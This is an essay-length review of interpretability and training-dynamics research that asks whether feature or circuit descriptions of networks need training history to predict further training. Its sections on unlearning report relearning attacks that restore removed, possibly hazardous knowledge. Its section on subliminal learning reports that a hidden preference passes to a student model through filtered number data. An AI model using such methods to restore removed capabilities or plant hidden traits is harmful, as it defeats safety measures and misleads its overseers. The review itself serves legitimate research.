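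A circuit's method may last longer than its parts. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) studied this using completions of sentences like the one about Mary and John. The researchers worked out the method that the finished models used, devised measures of whether a model was using it, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, the method stayed the same while the circuit's components and size could change. Because the measures were based on the final circuit, they could show that an early checkpoint wasn't using the final method, but not what it was doing instead.

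Circuits can also persist through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a new purpose. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified a circuit in the language model Llama-7B that keeps track of which object is in which box. The researchers then tested the same components in three fine-tuned versions and concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism.

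Biderman and colleagues conclude from such results that a scientific theory should describe mechanisms at a level where they stay the same. "One head moves the subject's number to the end of the phrase" is a better candidate for a closed description than a list of particular heads, at least while training continues as before. But the general description may not predict what happens if someone disables a head or changes the training data, because then it can matter which head moves the number.

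A change in a circuit's components doesn't by itself show that the circuit has memory. In the previous section, the student's distance from its teacher changes throughout training on fresh data, but its present value is enough to predict the next. Still, there is a general reason to doubt that features are closed, even when they account for all of a network's behaviour.

Suppose an output is u = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, where both activations equal 1 and w₂ is currently 0. A description that keeps a₁ and drops a₂ gives u exactly. If the error is e, a gradient step of size α on half the squared error changes each weight by −αe times its activation. That is −αe for both weights, so the output changes by −2αe. Someone who knew only about a₁ would predict a change of −αe, missing the half that comes from a₂, even though a₂ had no effect on the output before the step.

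Bernas and colleagues chose components to preserve predictions, but those components left out most of the variation in the activations. Much of the omitted variation could still affect learning in this way.

Bernas and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the final checkpoint's activations from components found at earlier ones. The median reconstruction error was 1.006, slightly worse than using the average activation, although the predictions kept most of their accuracy. They used the final checkpoint to fit the translation between the two sets of components, so this isn't a forecast. They also acknowledge that it doesn't follow individual features through training.

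A direct test for memory would forecast the features or circuits at the next checkpoint twice, once from their current values and once from their current and earlier values. If the second forecast were consistently better on new training runs, the description would have memory. None of these tracking studies made that comparison. Hofmann and Mäder's experiment used a history of tasks and losses, so it provides little evidence about memory in features or circuits. Another approach is to compare networks that currently match but have different histories.

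Measurement error could make such a test misleading. Suppose a feature's true strength doesn't change, but each measurement has an independent random error with a variance of 1, perhaps because each autoencoder starts from a different seed. Predicting the next measurement from the latest one gives an average squared error of 2, while predicting it from the average of the last ten gives 1.1. The earlier measurements help only by averaging out the error, so measuring the same checkpoint ten times would help just as much. Researchers should try that before attributing the improvement to training history.

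Forecasting a circuit also requires a rule for when two checkpoints contain the same one. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) starts with the idea that circuits are units that compete to survive gradient descent, but ends up treating where one circuit stops and another starts as the main problem. In Pythia-1b, for instance, many neurons stayed while the head changed, so whether the circuit survived depends on how one defines it.

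### Describing the weights themselves

Training acts on the weights, so a description of the weights might come closer to being closed than a description of the activations. Turner and colleagues review methods that split a network's weights into parts,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

where each part has as many entries as θ itself, though most may be zero. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition looks for parts that are simple and that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. A later method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses simpler parts and is easier to scale, and researchers have extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

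If the parts add up exactly to θ, they determine all the weights, so together with the optimizer variables and the position in the data and schedule, they are closed under ordinary training. But this description is at least as large as the full state. It becomes simpler only when a researcher drops parts or replaces them with labels such as "closes brackets", and many different sets of numbers can fit the same label. A gradient step also changes θ as a whole, so the researcher needs a further rule to decide which part has changed.

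Even a complete table of virtual weights need not be closed. Virtual weights are products of the network's matrices, and networks with different weights but the same products can learn at different speeds, as in the two-weight network.

Cammarata proposes to do without a separate dictionary. His working hypothesis is that a network's neurons are already understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. When he and others first studied the image model InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. He reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes a related result from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, in which removing the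 weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

If Cammarata is right, tracking features through training becomes easier, because each neuron keeps the same index from one checkpoint to the next and the features don't depend on an autoencoder's random seed. A list of what each neuron responds to would still leave out the strengths of its connections. In Pythia-1b, those connections changed enough during training that many of the same neurons came to work through a different attention head.

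## Experiments on networks with the same present and different pasts

Two networks can look alike now even though they were trained differently. A difference later found between them may be due to memory, or only to path dependence or an incomplete description. Path dependence means that networks end up in different states even though the last stage of their training was the same. An incomplete description assigns the same value to networks that differ in some other way.

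Path dependence doesn't imply memory. The valley that a ball rolls into may depend on how someone pushed it off the ridge, but once the ball is lying there, seeing it is enough to predict that it will stay. An incomplete description doesn't imply memory either, as we saw with the coin tosses announced one step late. All the experiments below are consistent with the past adding nothing to predictions made from the full state.

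### Reversing the order of two tasks

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same 50,000 images of all ten digits, in the same batches. Mutlu reset the optimizer before this shared training, so only the weights could carry the effect of the earlier order.

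A pair counted as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs matched within 10,000 updates. When they matched, the two networks in a pair still gave different answers for 3.06% of images on average. After 10,000 updates, each network got about 1.5% of images wrong and the pairs disagreed on 2.7%, which suggests the two networks mostly made different mistakes.

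To compare activations, Mutlu used a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by relabelling, rotation or overall scaling. Mutlu averaged it over two layers and subtracted the result from 1. The matched pairs had an average difference of 0.139, with a range from 0.103 to 0.212.

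A difference of 0.139 is hard to interpret. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated ReLU units whose activations vary equally. Doubling one unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs, but lowers the layer's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.857, a difference of 0.143. So a difference of this size needn't mean that the networks learned different features, although rescaling can't explain why they disagreed on 3% of the images.

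The difference didn't fade with more training. In a longer experiment with five pairs, it was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, or about 128 passes through the data. With so few pairs, the rise could be due to chance. Weight decay might have gradually removed some traces of the past, but Mutlu didn't use it. A network that already fits its training data also has very small gradients, so further training may do little to reduce the difference between two such networks.

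Mutlu ran several controls:

- Perhaps the effect arose because the two tasks had different labels. In five new pairs, one task was therefore upright digits and the other was the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. All five pairs matched in accuracy, with an average difference of 0.162.
- A ReLU unit that is off for every image receives no gradient and can't recover by itself. LeakyReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero, avoids this. After 50,000 updates at the same learning rate, the difference was 0.155 with ReLU and 0.115 with LeakyReLU. It was smaller in all five pairs, but the usual statistical tests didn't reach significance.
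- Perhaps one network had lost information about the digits. Mutlu froze the 20 original pairs and trained a new output layer on each network's activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the two networks in a pair did almost equally well. With 50, the networks that had learned 0–4 first were 0.58 percentage points more accurate.

The result with 50 examples is the closest of these to a test for memory, because it shows how the networks respond to new training. But the networks that had learned 0–4 first were already 0.12 points more accurate before that training, so their advantage may partly reflect their present accuracy.

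The experiment shows path dependence and that accuracy is an incomplete description. It doesn't show how much the order of the tasks matters compared with any other small change, because Mutlu reports no pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but with, say, different batches. Such pairs might also have ended up with different activations. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compares training runs with slightly perturbed copies and describes training as highly sensitive to initial conditions.

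### Reaching the same setting by different routes

An experimenter tests a magnet for hysteresis by bringing the field back to the same value along different routes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, did something similar with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers to favour the one people prefer. Pollanen treats a higher value of β, a setting in DPO, as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, although in DPO's original derivation a higher β also penalizes moving away from the starting model.

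One group of models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 steps at 0.01. All were copies of Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, and Pollanen ran each route with five random seeds. The scores below compare the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers, adjusted for length, and a positive score means that the model favours the right answer:

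| Test | 200 steps at 0.01 | 200 at 0.02, then 200 at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 |
| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 |

Pollanen concludes that training at the higher β did damage that lowering β didn't undo. But the second group also trained for twice as long. In Pollanen's view this makes its lower scores more striking, but longer preference training might itself have lowered them. A control group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would help to separate the two explanations, but Pollanen doesn't report one.

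The logic score is also noisy. It combines only three test items, and in a separate series of runs, a model trained for 200 steps at 0.01 scored +0.04 instead of +0.29. Even if the gap is real, more training at 0.01 might close it, which would make it a delay rather than hysteresis. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of path dependence and no evidence of memory, because a test for memory has to start from equal scores and the two groups' scores already differed.

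*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) contains a test closer to the one for magnets. It started one network with probability spread broadly over the possible answers and another with it concentrated, then trained both under the same setting. Over a range of values of that setting, each network stayed in the kind of state in which it started. This is path dependence, although the test used only two random seeds. Outside that range, the optimizer could push a network out of the broad state even where the training objective made that state stable, much as heat can flip a region of a magnet. Within the range, predicting which state a network will stay in does not require its history, because its present probabilities show which state it is in.

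Some networks show no hysteresis in such tests. Molnar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Neural-Implicit Laser Absorption Tomography for Quantitative Imaging of Unsteady Flames*, trained networks to work out the temperature and water vapour in a flame from how much laser light it absorbs. The loss had one term for fitting the measurements and another that penalized rough solutions, with a weight γ setting the balance between them.

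In simulated data, the best value of γ was around 10⁻⁸. Molnar and colleagues trained ten networks at that value throughout. They trained ten more starting at 10⁻¹⁰ and another ten starting at 10⁻⁶, and switched both groups to 10⁻⁸ halfway through. After the switch, the two parts of the loss quickly moved onto the path followed by the networks trained at 10⁻⁸ from the start. Molnar and colleagues conclude that training wasn't path-dependent.

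But they compared only the two parts of the loss, not the networks' weights or activations. Mutlu's pairs would also have shown little path dependence if accuracy had been the only measurement. The tomography result shows that a coarse description can lose its dependence on the route, which is useful for choosing γ, but the full states may still have differed.

### Phases of training

Researchers can also look for the effects of different pasts by following many runs of the same task. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained networks on several tasks, using 40 random seeds for each, and summarized every checkpoint with 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. The model assumes that a run moves between a few hidden states as a Markov chain, and that the statistics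 follow a different bell curve in each state.

One of the tasks was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Networks often memorize the training examples of this task long before they learn to answer new ones. In the fitted model, several routes led from the initial state to the state in which the networks had learned the task. Some runs went there directly, while slower ones passed through one or two other states. Hu and colleagues call a state a "detour" if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to learn more slowly.

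They then used the share of checkpoints that each run spent in each state to account for how long the run took to reach a chosen accuracy. R² is the proportion of the variation that this explains:

| Task | R² | Did the runs take different routes? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainders | 0.977 | Yes |
| Finding 3 relevant bits among 40 | 0.961 | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 images, unstable network | 0.905 | Yes |
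| Addition with remainders, stabilized | 0.514 | No |
| CIFAR-100 images, standard network | 0.094 | No |
| MNIST digits | 0.049 | No |

Hu and colleagues point out that this isn't a forecast, because it uses the whole run. A run that is slow to leave a state spends more of its checkpoints there, so some of the high R² values may come from measuring the same slowness twice.

The routes also depended on the training setup. Removing two stabilizing parts of the CIFAR-100 network made its runs take different routes. On the addition task, using a stabilizing layer and smaller batches made the networks learn about 30 times faster and all follow the same route.

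Fitting the hidden Markov model doesn't test whether its states have the Markov property, because the model assumes they do. Hu and colleagues report that their model can generally predict the next statistics from previous ones, but they don't compare this with a prediction from the present statistics alone, which would test for memory. Their results show that runs of the same task can take different routes, but they don't show that knowing the route improves predictions made from the present statistics.

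ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* later applied the method to the addition task. The model used only the weight statistics to divide training into three phases, which roughly matched memorizing the examples, learning to answer new ones, and stabilizing. The present weights therefore contain information about the phase of training that someone might otherwise look for in past losses.

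### The next few updates

A more direct way to look for memory is to give networks with different pasts the same further training. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis did this over a few updates in *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD* (2026). They trained two copies of an image classifier on the same batch of images, altered differently for each copy. For example, they changed the colours for one copy and blurred the images for the other. Both copies then trained on the same second batch. The researchers measured how far apart the copies' predictions were on 2,000 other images before and after the second batch.

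Sevetlidis and Pavlidis tested 50 combinations of dataset, network and training settings. The second batch significantly widened the gap in 35 of them and narrowed it in 12. They treat a widening gap as proof of memory. They argue that if the predictions were closed, the second batch would act on both copies in the same way, and a fixed random process can't make two probability distributions easier to tell apart.

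But the gap between two copies can widen even when the description is closed. In the balanced two-weight network, the output is a closed description and follows u′ = 2u(2 − u). Two copies with outputs of 0.1 and 0.2 reach 0.56 and 0.90 after half a time unit, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.34 although neither copy has any memory. The argument works only if training acts on each image's predicted probabilities like a table of transition probabilities, which gradient descent generally doesn't.

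Sevetlidis and Pavlidis got better evidence by repeating the experiment but resetting the optimizer before the second batch, which erased the momentum and left the weights and predictions unchanged. The gap widened in 22 of the 50 combinations instead of 35, and the average effect changed direction in 14. Predictions are therefore an incomplete description of training, because the same predictions followed by the same batch led to different results depending on the momentum.

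A record of recent training would probably help someone who couldn't see the momentum, as an earlier photograph helps with the ball. The researchers didn't test whether earlier predictions would be enough. They say that the weights and optimizer variables together may still be Markov.

### Loss of plasticity

After long training, a network may become worse at learning new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens each, and repeated this cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They discarded each copy so that the Vietnamese training didn't affect later tests.

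All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million weights (not counting those that represent tokens) got worse after the first cycle, and one with 83 million got worse only after the seventh. Larger models improved at first, presumably because some of what they had learned from other languages was useful for Vietnamese. The researchers reset the optimizer at the start of each task, so optimizer variables left over from earlier tasks can't explain the decline.

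These results show that a network's response to new data depends on its earlier training. They don't show that a particular description of the network has memory, because the researchers didn't compare models that had the same value on some measure but had trained for different lengths of time. A measurement of the present weights might predict the decline as well as the training history does. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the decline was accompanied by larger weights, inactive units and attention heads that had stopped doing much, but none of these gave a complete diagnosis.

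*Local Redundancy* (2026) proposes a better measurement of the present network. In image classifiers trained on thousands of tasks in sequence, this measurement predicted accuracy on later tasks better than weight size or the number of inactive units. It also helped choose which checkpoint to adapt to new time-series data when the validation loss had levelled off. Such checkpoints have nearly the same loss but respond differently to further training, so the loss is an incomplete description of them. Measuring one more property of the present network improves the prediction without any record of the past. This agrees with Hofmann and Mäder's experiment, in which recorded history didn't predict future learning better than measurements of the current checkpoint.

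Training settings affect plasticity too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested nine versions of a model with a billion weights, pretrained with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. At each learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The model that was best after pretraining wasn't always best after fine-tuning, so pretraining performance alone doesn't reliably predict how well a model will adapt.

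Some effects of this history can be reversed. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can restore many of the conditions under which networks learn new features. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that networks lose less plasticity when tasks change gradually instead of abruptly. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found a loss of plasticity in models trained on a constant mixture of languages, so abrupt changes aren't necessary for it.

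### Relearning removed knowledge

The clearest evidence of memory comes from attempts to remove knowledge from a model, such as facts that would help someone build a weapon. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one language model on English and Korean and another, which they call the oracle, on English only. They then trained two student models to copy the oracle's outputs on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

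Both students ended up matching the oracle almost perfectly. The researchers then trained the students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student relearned Korean much faster than the oracle and the student that had started with random weights, which both learned it at about the same rate. The same thing happened when the skill to be removed was multiplication and division.

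The outputs on English and Korean text therefore have memory. The students' present outputs were nearly the same, but only one student had been good at predicting Korean. Someone with the old test results could have predicted which would relearn faster. The two-weight network shows how this can happen, since two versions with the same output can have different learning operators. The match wasn't exact, though, so very precise measurements of the present outputs might also have distinguished the students.

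Lee and colleagues also changed the weights of models that had already undergone unlearning. They shrank the weights, added random noise, and then trained the damaged model to reproduce its outputs from before the damage. More damage generally made the removed skill harder to relearn, but it also required more retraining. As with the relay that someone switches by hand, changing the present state changes the response even though the earlier history is the same.

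Accuracy describes a network even less completely than its outputs do. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods whose checkpoints had almost equal accuracy on the removed knowledge. After the same attempt to restore the knowledge, one method's checkpoints consistently recovered less of it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a structural measurement taken before relearning partly predicts the recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Some versions recovered little because unlearning had damaged them in general.

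Networks don't always relearn quickly what they have unlearned. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators that had unlearned something with generators retrained without it. On the face dataset CelebA, all the unlearned models recovered more than the retrained one, but on MNIST they all recovered less.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning also involves a difference that ordinary tests can miss. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in language models, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts. In a typical version, described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to cats, then train a student, another copy of the original model, on the numbers. The student then tends to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues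 found that this effect occurred when teacher and student came from the same base model.

The learning operator gives a simple explanation. Let r be an output that measures the preference and n an unrelated output, such as one for a number. K is the entry of the learning operator that links them. If a small training step of size ε raises the teacher's r, it also changes its n by εK. A student with the same initial weights that takes a step of size α towards the teacher's new n changes its own r by

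αεK × K = αεK²,

which is never negative. If the student has different initial weights, its own entry K′ replaces the second K. Compared with a control student that copies the untrained teacher, its r then changes by αεKK′, which can have either sign. This holds only for small steps, but it shows why a shared starting point should help.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the starting point has to be the same. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differed in their initial weights, in the order of their pretraining data, or in both. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical increase in the animal's probability in those cases:

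| Shared by teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initial weights weren't necessary, but the effect was usually much weaker without them. In OLMo, another family of models, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing neither the weights nor the pretraining data. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of its written numbers, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs from the same model.

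They also trained students from different Pythia checkpoints on numbers from teachers at different checkpoints. Some checkpoints made better teachers than students. After they corrected for how close the checkpoints were, a product of one number for the teacher and one for the student accounted for about 95–98% of the variation. The formula above is also a product, but it implies that each checkpoint is equally good in both roles, so it can't be the whole explanation.

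A teacher's measured preference didn't determine how much of it the student acquired. In one experiment, teachers learned to prefer bears from documents that stated the preference either at the start or at the end. Both kinds of teacher were about equally biased, but those trained on documents that stated the preference at the start passed on much less of it. Tang and colleagues conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires looking at its training data.

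This experiment shows only that the preference score is an incomplete description, so that conclusion is too strong. The students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities and never saw the teacher's documents. Given the probabilities the teacher would assign to any text, knowing the documents would not improve a prediction of what the student will learn.

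## The argument from coarse-graining to training history, premise by premise

Tang and colleagues went from an incomplete measurement of their teachers to the conclusion that one has to look at the teachers' training data. A more general argument makes the same move for any description of a network in terms of features or circuits. It has four premises:

1. Given the full state of a training run, the past adds nothing to predictions of its future.
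2. A feature or circuit description gives many full states the same value.
3. Descriptions that do this usually lack the Markov property.
4. When a description lacks the Markov property, its past improves predictions of its future.

The conclusion is that anyone using a network's features or circuits to predict how further training will change it also needs its training history. A further step is the claim that understanding the finished network also requires that history.

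The past can still improve a prediction under premise 1, but only because it is evidence about parts of the present state that the description drops.

### The full state and what descriptions drop

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. Biderman and colleagues even open their case for studying training with an example of it, pointing out that the position, velocity and acceleration of a tennis ball are enough to predict its motion.

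People are often part of the process, though, which makes it easy to leave something out of the full state. Suppose an engineer lowers the learning rate whenever the loss has spiked twice in a week. Two runs with the same weights, optimizer variables and position in the data may get different learning rates tomorrow, so the full state has to include the engineer's log. Biderman and colleagues want developers to step in when a model is trending towards memorizing sensitive text. The full state of a run managed that way would have to include its past measurements.

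Premise 2 is true of the feature and circuit descriptions that researchers use. But merging many full states is a problem only if those states differ in how the description will change. Ignoring the order of a layer's hidden units, for example, merges many states harmlessly.

A description could also be nearly lossless. If we round every weight to six decimal places, many full states share the same rounded weights, but those weights still predict their own next values very well. The predictions may get worse over a long run. If training magnifies small differences by 1% per step, a rounding error of half a millionth is still tiny after ten steps but grows to about 0.01 after a thousand. Rounded weights are also no easier to understand than exact ones, so this way of avoiding premise 2 is of little use to someone who wants features.

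### Do these descriptions usually lose the Markov property?

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, give an example of a description that is complete for one purpose but not for another. They studied recurrent networks, which feed their activity at each moment back in at the next. In the simplest version, each network has four long lists of weights, and four averages of products of these weights, called overlaps, determine its response to every input.

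Two networks built with the same four overlaps had identical activity and outputs, even with noise added to the input. But when trained on the same task, one network's loss stayed on a plateau for a while and the other's didn't. So the four overlaps determine everything a network does now, but not how it will learn.

*Training, learning and inference* (2026) reports a similar result for 13 training runs of nanoGPT, a small language model. Runs with similar loss, similar accuracy or the same number of training steps could later differ in their capabilities. A capability could also appear, decline and later recover.

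Results like these show that the hidden variables matter, a weaker claim than premise 3. The hidden variable also mattered in the example of the late coin tosses, but that description had no memory. To show that a description lacks the Markov property, one also has to show that its past contains information about the hidden variables. That is likely for Ger and Barak's networks, because the hidden overlaps affect how fast the visible ones change, but the two identical networks alone don't establish it.

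"Usually" is also a problem, because its meaning depends on which population of cases is being counted. Geiger's result that lumpable chains form a null set applies to exact closure in chains with random transition probabilities. But researchers don't pick descriptions at random. Physicists kept pressure, volume and temperature because these variables predict one another so well.

Interpretability researchers mostly choose descriptions that people can understand and that account for a model's present outputs. Neither criterion selects for closed descriptions, whose present state is enough to predict their future, so probably few of the chosen descriptions are closed. This is a guess, because nobody has counted how many are. Testing it would require comparing forecasts made with and without the past for a large sample of published features and circuits.

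Premise 3 is also more plausible for fine-tuning than for a few more steps of the same training. Late in training, most features hardly change from one step to the next, so predicting that they will stay the same works very well, and the description is nearly closed. If a developer then fine-tunes the model on new data, differences between networks that had looked the same can start to matter, as they did for the two-weight networks when the target changed.

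### How much the past adds

For an ideal predictor, premise 4 follows from the definition of the Markov property. But the amount can be tiny, as it was for the four-state chain that the observer saw only as A or B.

Real predictors also have to learn from a limited number of examples, and extra information can make them worse. Hofmann and Mäder ran into this problem. They trained 36 small networks, each on 12 tasks in a row and then on a shared task, and used six more as a control. At four points during the shared task, they trained a copy of each network for 100 updates on something new and recorded how much its loss fell. The baseline model predicted this drop from 748 measurements of the current checkpoint. The history models used the same measurements plus the record of past tasks and losses.

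The main history model's error was 21.4% larger than the baseline's, with a 90% interval from 8.1% smaller to 91.9% larger. This doesn't mean that the history was misleading, because an ideal predictor can't do worse with more information. Hofmann and Mäder had only 24 networks for fitting the models, and a larger history model fitted those networks better than the baseline but did worse on other networks, a sign of overfitting. A simpler summary of the history, which was less prone to overfitting, did about as well as the baseline.

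They tested only six networks and estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take at least 195. The baseline was also far more detailed than a typical list of features. So the experiment is modest evidence that a detailed description of the present network makes its history redundant, and it provides little evidence about whether a short description has memory.

Their second study is closer to that question. They trained 1,560 small networks for up to 240 epochs (passes through the data) and tried to forecast each network's final test error. These are the average errors in the logarithm of the forecast:

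| Forecast based on | After 12 epochs | After 24 | After 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current validation error, assumed not to change | 0.680 | 0.496 | 0.319 |
| Latest measurements of the run | 0.545 | 0.434 | 0.378 |
| Compact summary of the history | 0.474 | 0.392 | 0.316 |

After 12 epochs, the history model's error was 30% smaller than that of the simplest forecast. But the latest measurements alone gave about two thirds of this improvement, partly because the simplest forecast assumes no further progress, which is likely to be wrong so early in training. After 48 epochs, the history model did no better than the simplest forecast.

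Hofmann and Mäder suggest that history helps only while the current state isn't yet informative about what one wants to predict. They formed this view after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test. If it is right, premise 4 matters most for long-range forecasts made early in a run.

The two kinds of past can also differ in how much they help with prediction. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then on task B, then on task A again. With plain gradient descent, every overlap, visible or hidden, returned to the value it had after the first round of A. Knowing that the network had once trained on B therefore didn't help predict what it would learn next. Knowing its initial weights did help, because they and the visible overlaps together determine the hidden ones.

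Ger and Barak then added random errors to the labels. The hidden overlaps drifted while the visible ones stayed almost the same. Someone with only past values of the visible overlaps would have seen almost no change. The training record would have included how long the noisy training had lasted, which helps to estimate the drift.

### Measuring another variable instead

The strongest objection to the argument comes from its own first premise. If the full state screens off the past, the present weights, optimizer variables and position in the data already contain all the information from the past that is useful for predicting further training. Someone whose feature description predicts badly can therefore measure something else about the current network instead of using its history.

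The missing variable can be a single number. To predict whether a model's refusal direction will weaken over the next thousand steps, it would be enough to know the probability that it will, given the full state. Knowing the history as well could not improve the prediction, though calculating that probability might take as much computation as running the training many times.

Ger and Barak added six hidden overlaps to the four visible ones. In linear networks, the current values of these ten numbers exactly determine their future values. For certain nonlinear networks, this also holds in the limit of large size, provided the weights keep following a bell curve. Ger and Barak derived these variables from the equations, without using any particular network's past.

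They also tested whether the hidden overlaps could replace a training record. They simulated ten pairs of nonlinear networks, with identical starting values within each pair, and trained one on a task that required holding a signal and the other on a task that required adding signals up. Both then learned the same third task. After adding a little noise to the measurements, the researchers could no longer tell from the visible overlaps which task a network had learned first, but they still could from the hidden ones.

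The objection is stronger for neural networks than for sealed boxes of relays, where a test may permanently change the settings. A researcher can train a copy of a network, observe the result, and discard the copy. The history can also be harder to get than the weights. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra says companies that give some access to a model's internals rarely share its training checkpoints.

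The reply is that one has to know which variable to measure. Ger and Barak could derive theirs because their networks were simple. Nobody can do that for a large language model, and a researcher who has its billions of weights in a file still doesn't know which combinations of them matter. The model's training history may help identify them.

For example, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2025) trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and tracked a measure of each head's complexity. Roughly, the measure is low if the head's weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss. Heads that did similar jobs at the end of training had similar complexity curves during training.

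A variant of the measure showed that some heads in the first layer were losing information about simple word patterns midway through training. This was unexpected, because disabling those heads still mainly hurt the prediction of word patterns. The researchers guessed that the heads had started to pass information to the second layer, and tests supported this. A second-layer head that closes nested brackets and quotation marks had come to depend on heads in the first layer.

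Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes a similar use of checkpoints. He and a colleague looked for heads that help a model work out whether "lamb" means an animal or a food. In a small model, certain heads began to attend to the word that shows which meaning is intended, such as "marinated", at the same time as the model began to tell the meanings apart. As Trott notes, the timing alone didn't prove that the heads were responsible. When the researchers disabled them, the model got worse at the task.

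In both cases, researchers used the training history to decide where to look, then tested the idea by intervening on the network. Once they know that a connection between two heads matters, they can look for it in another model without seeing any of that model's earlier checkpoints. The reply is good advice for choosing measurements, but the original conclusion is still too strong, because predicting further training from features requires more information, and the history is only one source of it.

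### Explaining a mechanism by its present parts

The further step from predicting training to understanding the finished network doesn't follow from the four premises. They concern how a description changes during training, and a finished network's weights no longer change. This step needs separate support, and there is a respectable opposing view.

Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, use the example of a kidney, which controls the concentration of the blood. What philosophers call a constitutive explanation of this control describes how the kidney's parts are organized now and what each does. If someone could build a kidney with the same parts in the same arrangement, the same explanation would apply to it, even though that kidney had never evolved or grown.

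Many researchers want this kind of explanation for neural networks. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the field ultimately seeks accounts of how a phenomenon arises from organized causal interactions among parts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a list of every calculation in a network would be useless for explaining the network's behaviour in a particular context. Researchers have to identify the parts that matter and alter them one at a time to see what each contributes.

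Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the view precise. They hold that the reason for a model's prediction is contained in its internal mechanisms. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations on some set of inputs. This definition doesn't mention training, so two networks with the same weights have the same faithful explanations, whatever their histories.

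This view has a parallel in an old debate about biological functions. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins criticized the assumption that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. One of his reasons, as *Functional Analysis and Etiology* summarizes it, is that a structure can't perform its function until it exists. Explaining its presence therefore requires citing its earlier causes. For Cummins, a part's function is its contribution to what the larger system can do. *Function Without Purpose* (Amundson and Lauder, 1994) points out that neither evolutionary nor present purposes play any role in his analysis.

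Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, disagrees with part of this. She argues that explanations of how bodies and brains operate also use a notion of normal function, roughly what a part is supposed to do. They can do so even if past natural selection determines what a part is supposed to do, and even though such functions don't themselves cause anything. Something similar may apply to networks. The present weights show that a head closes simple brackets and fails on nested ones. Calling the failure a malfunction requires a standard, which might come from what training rewarded or from what users want now, so it needn't be historical.

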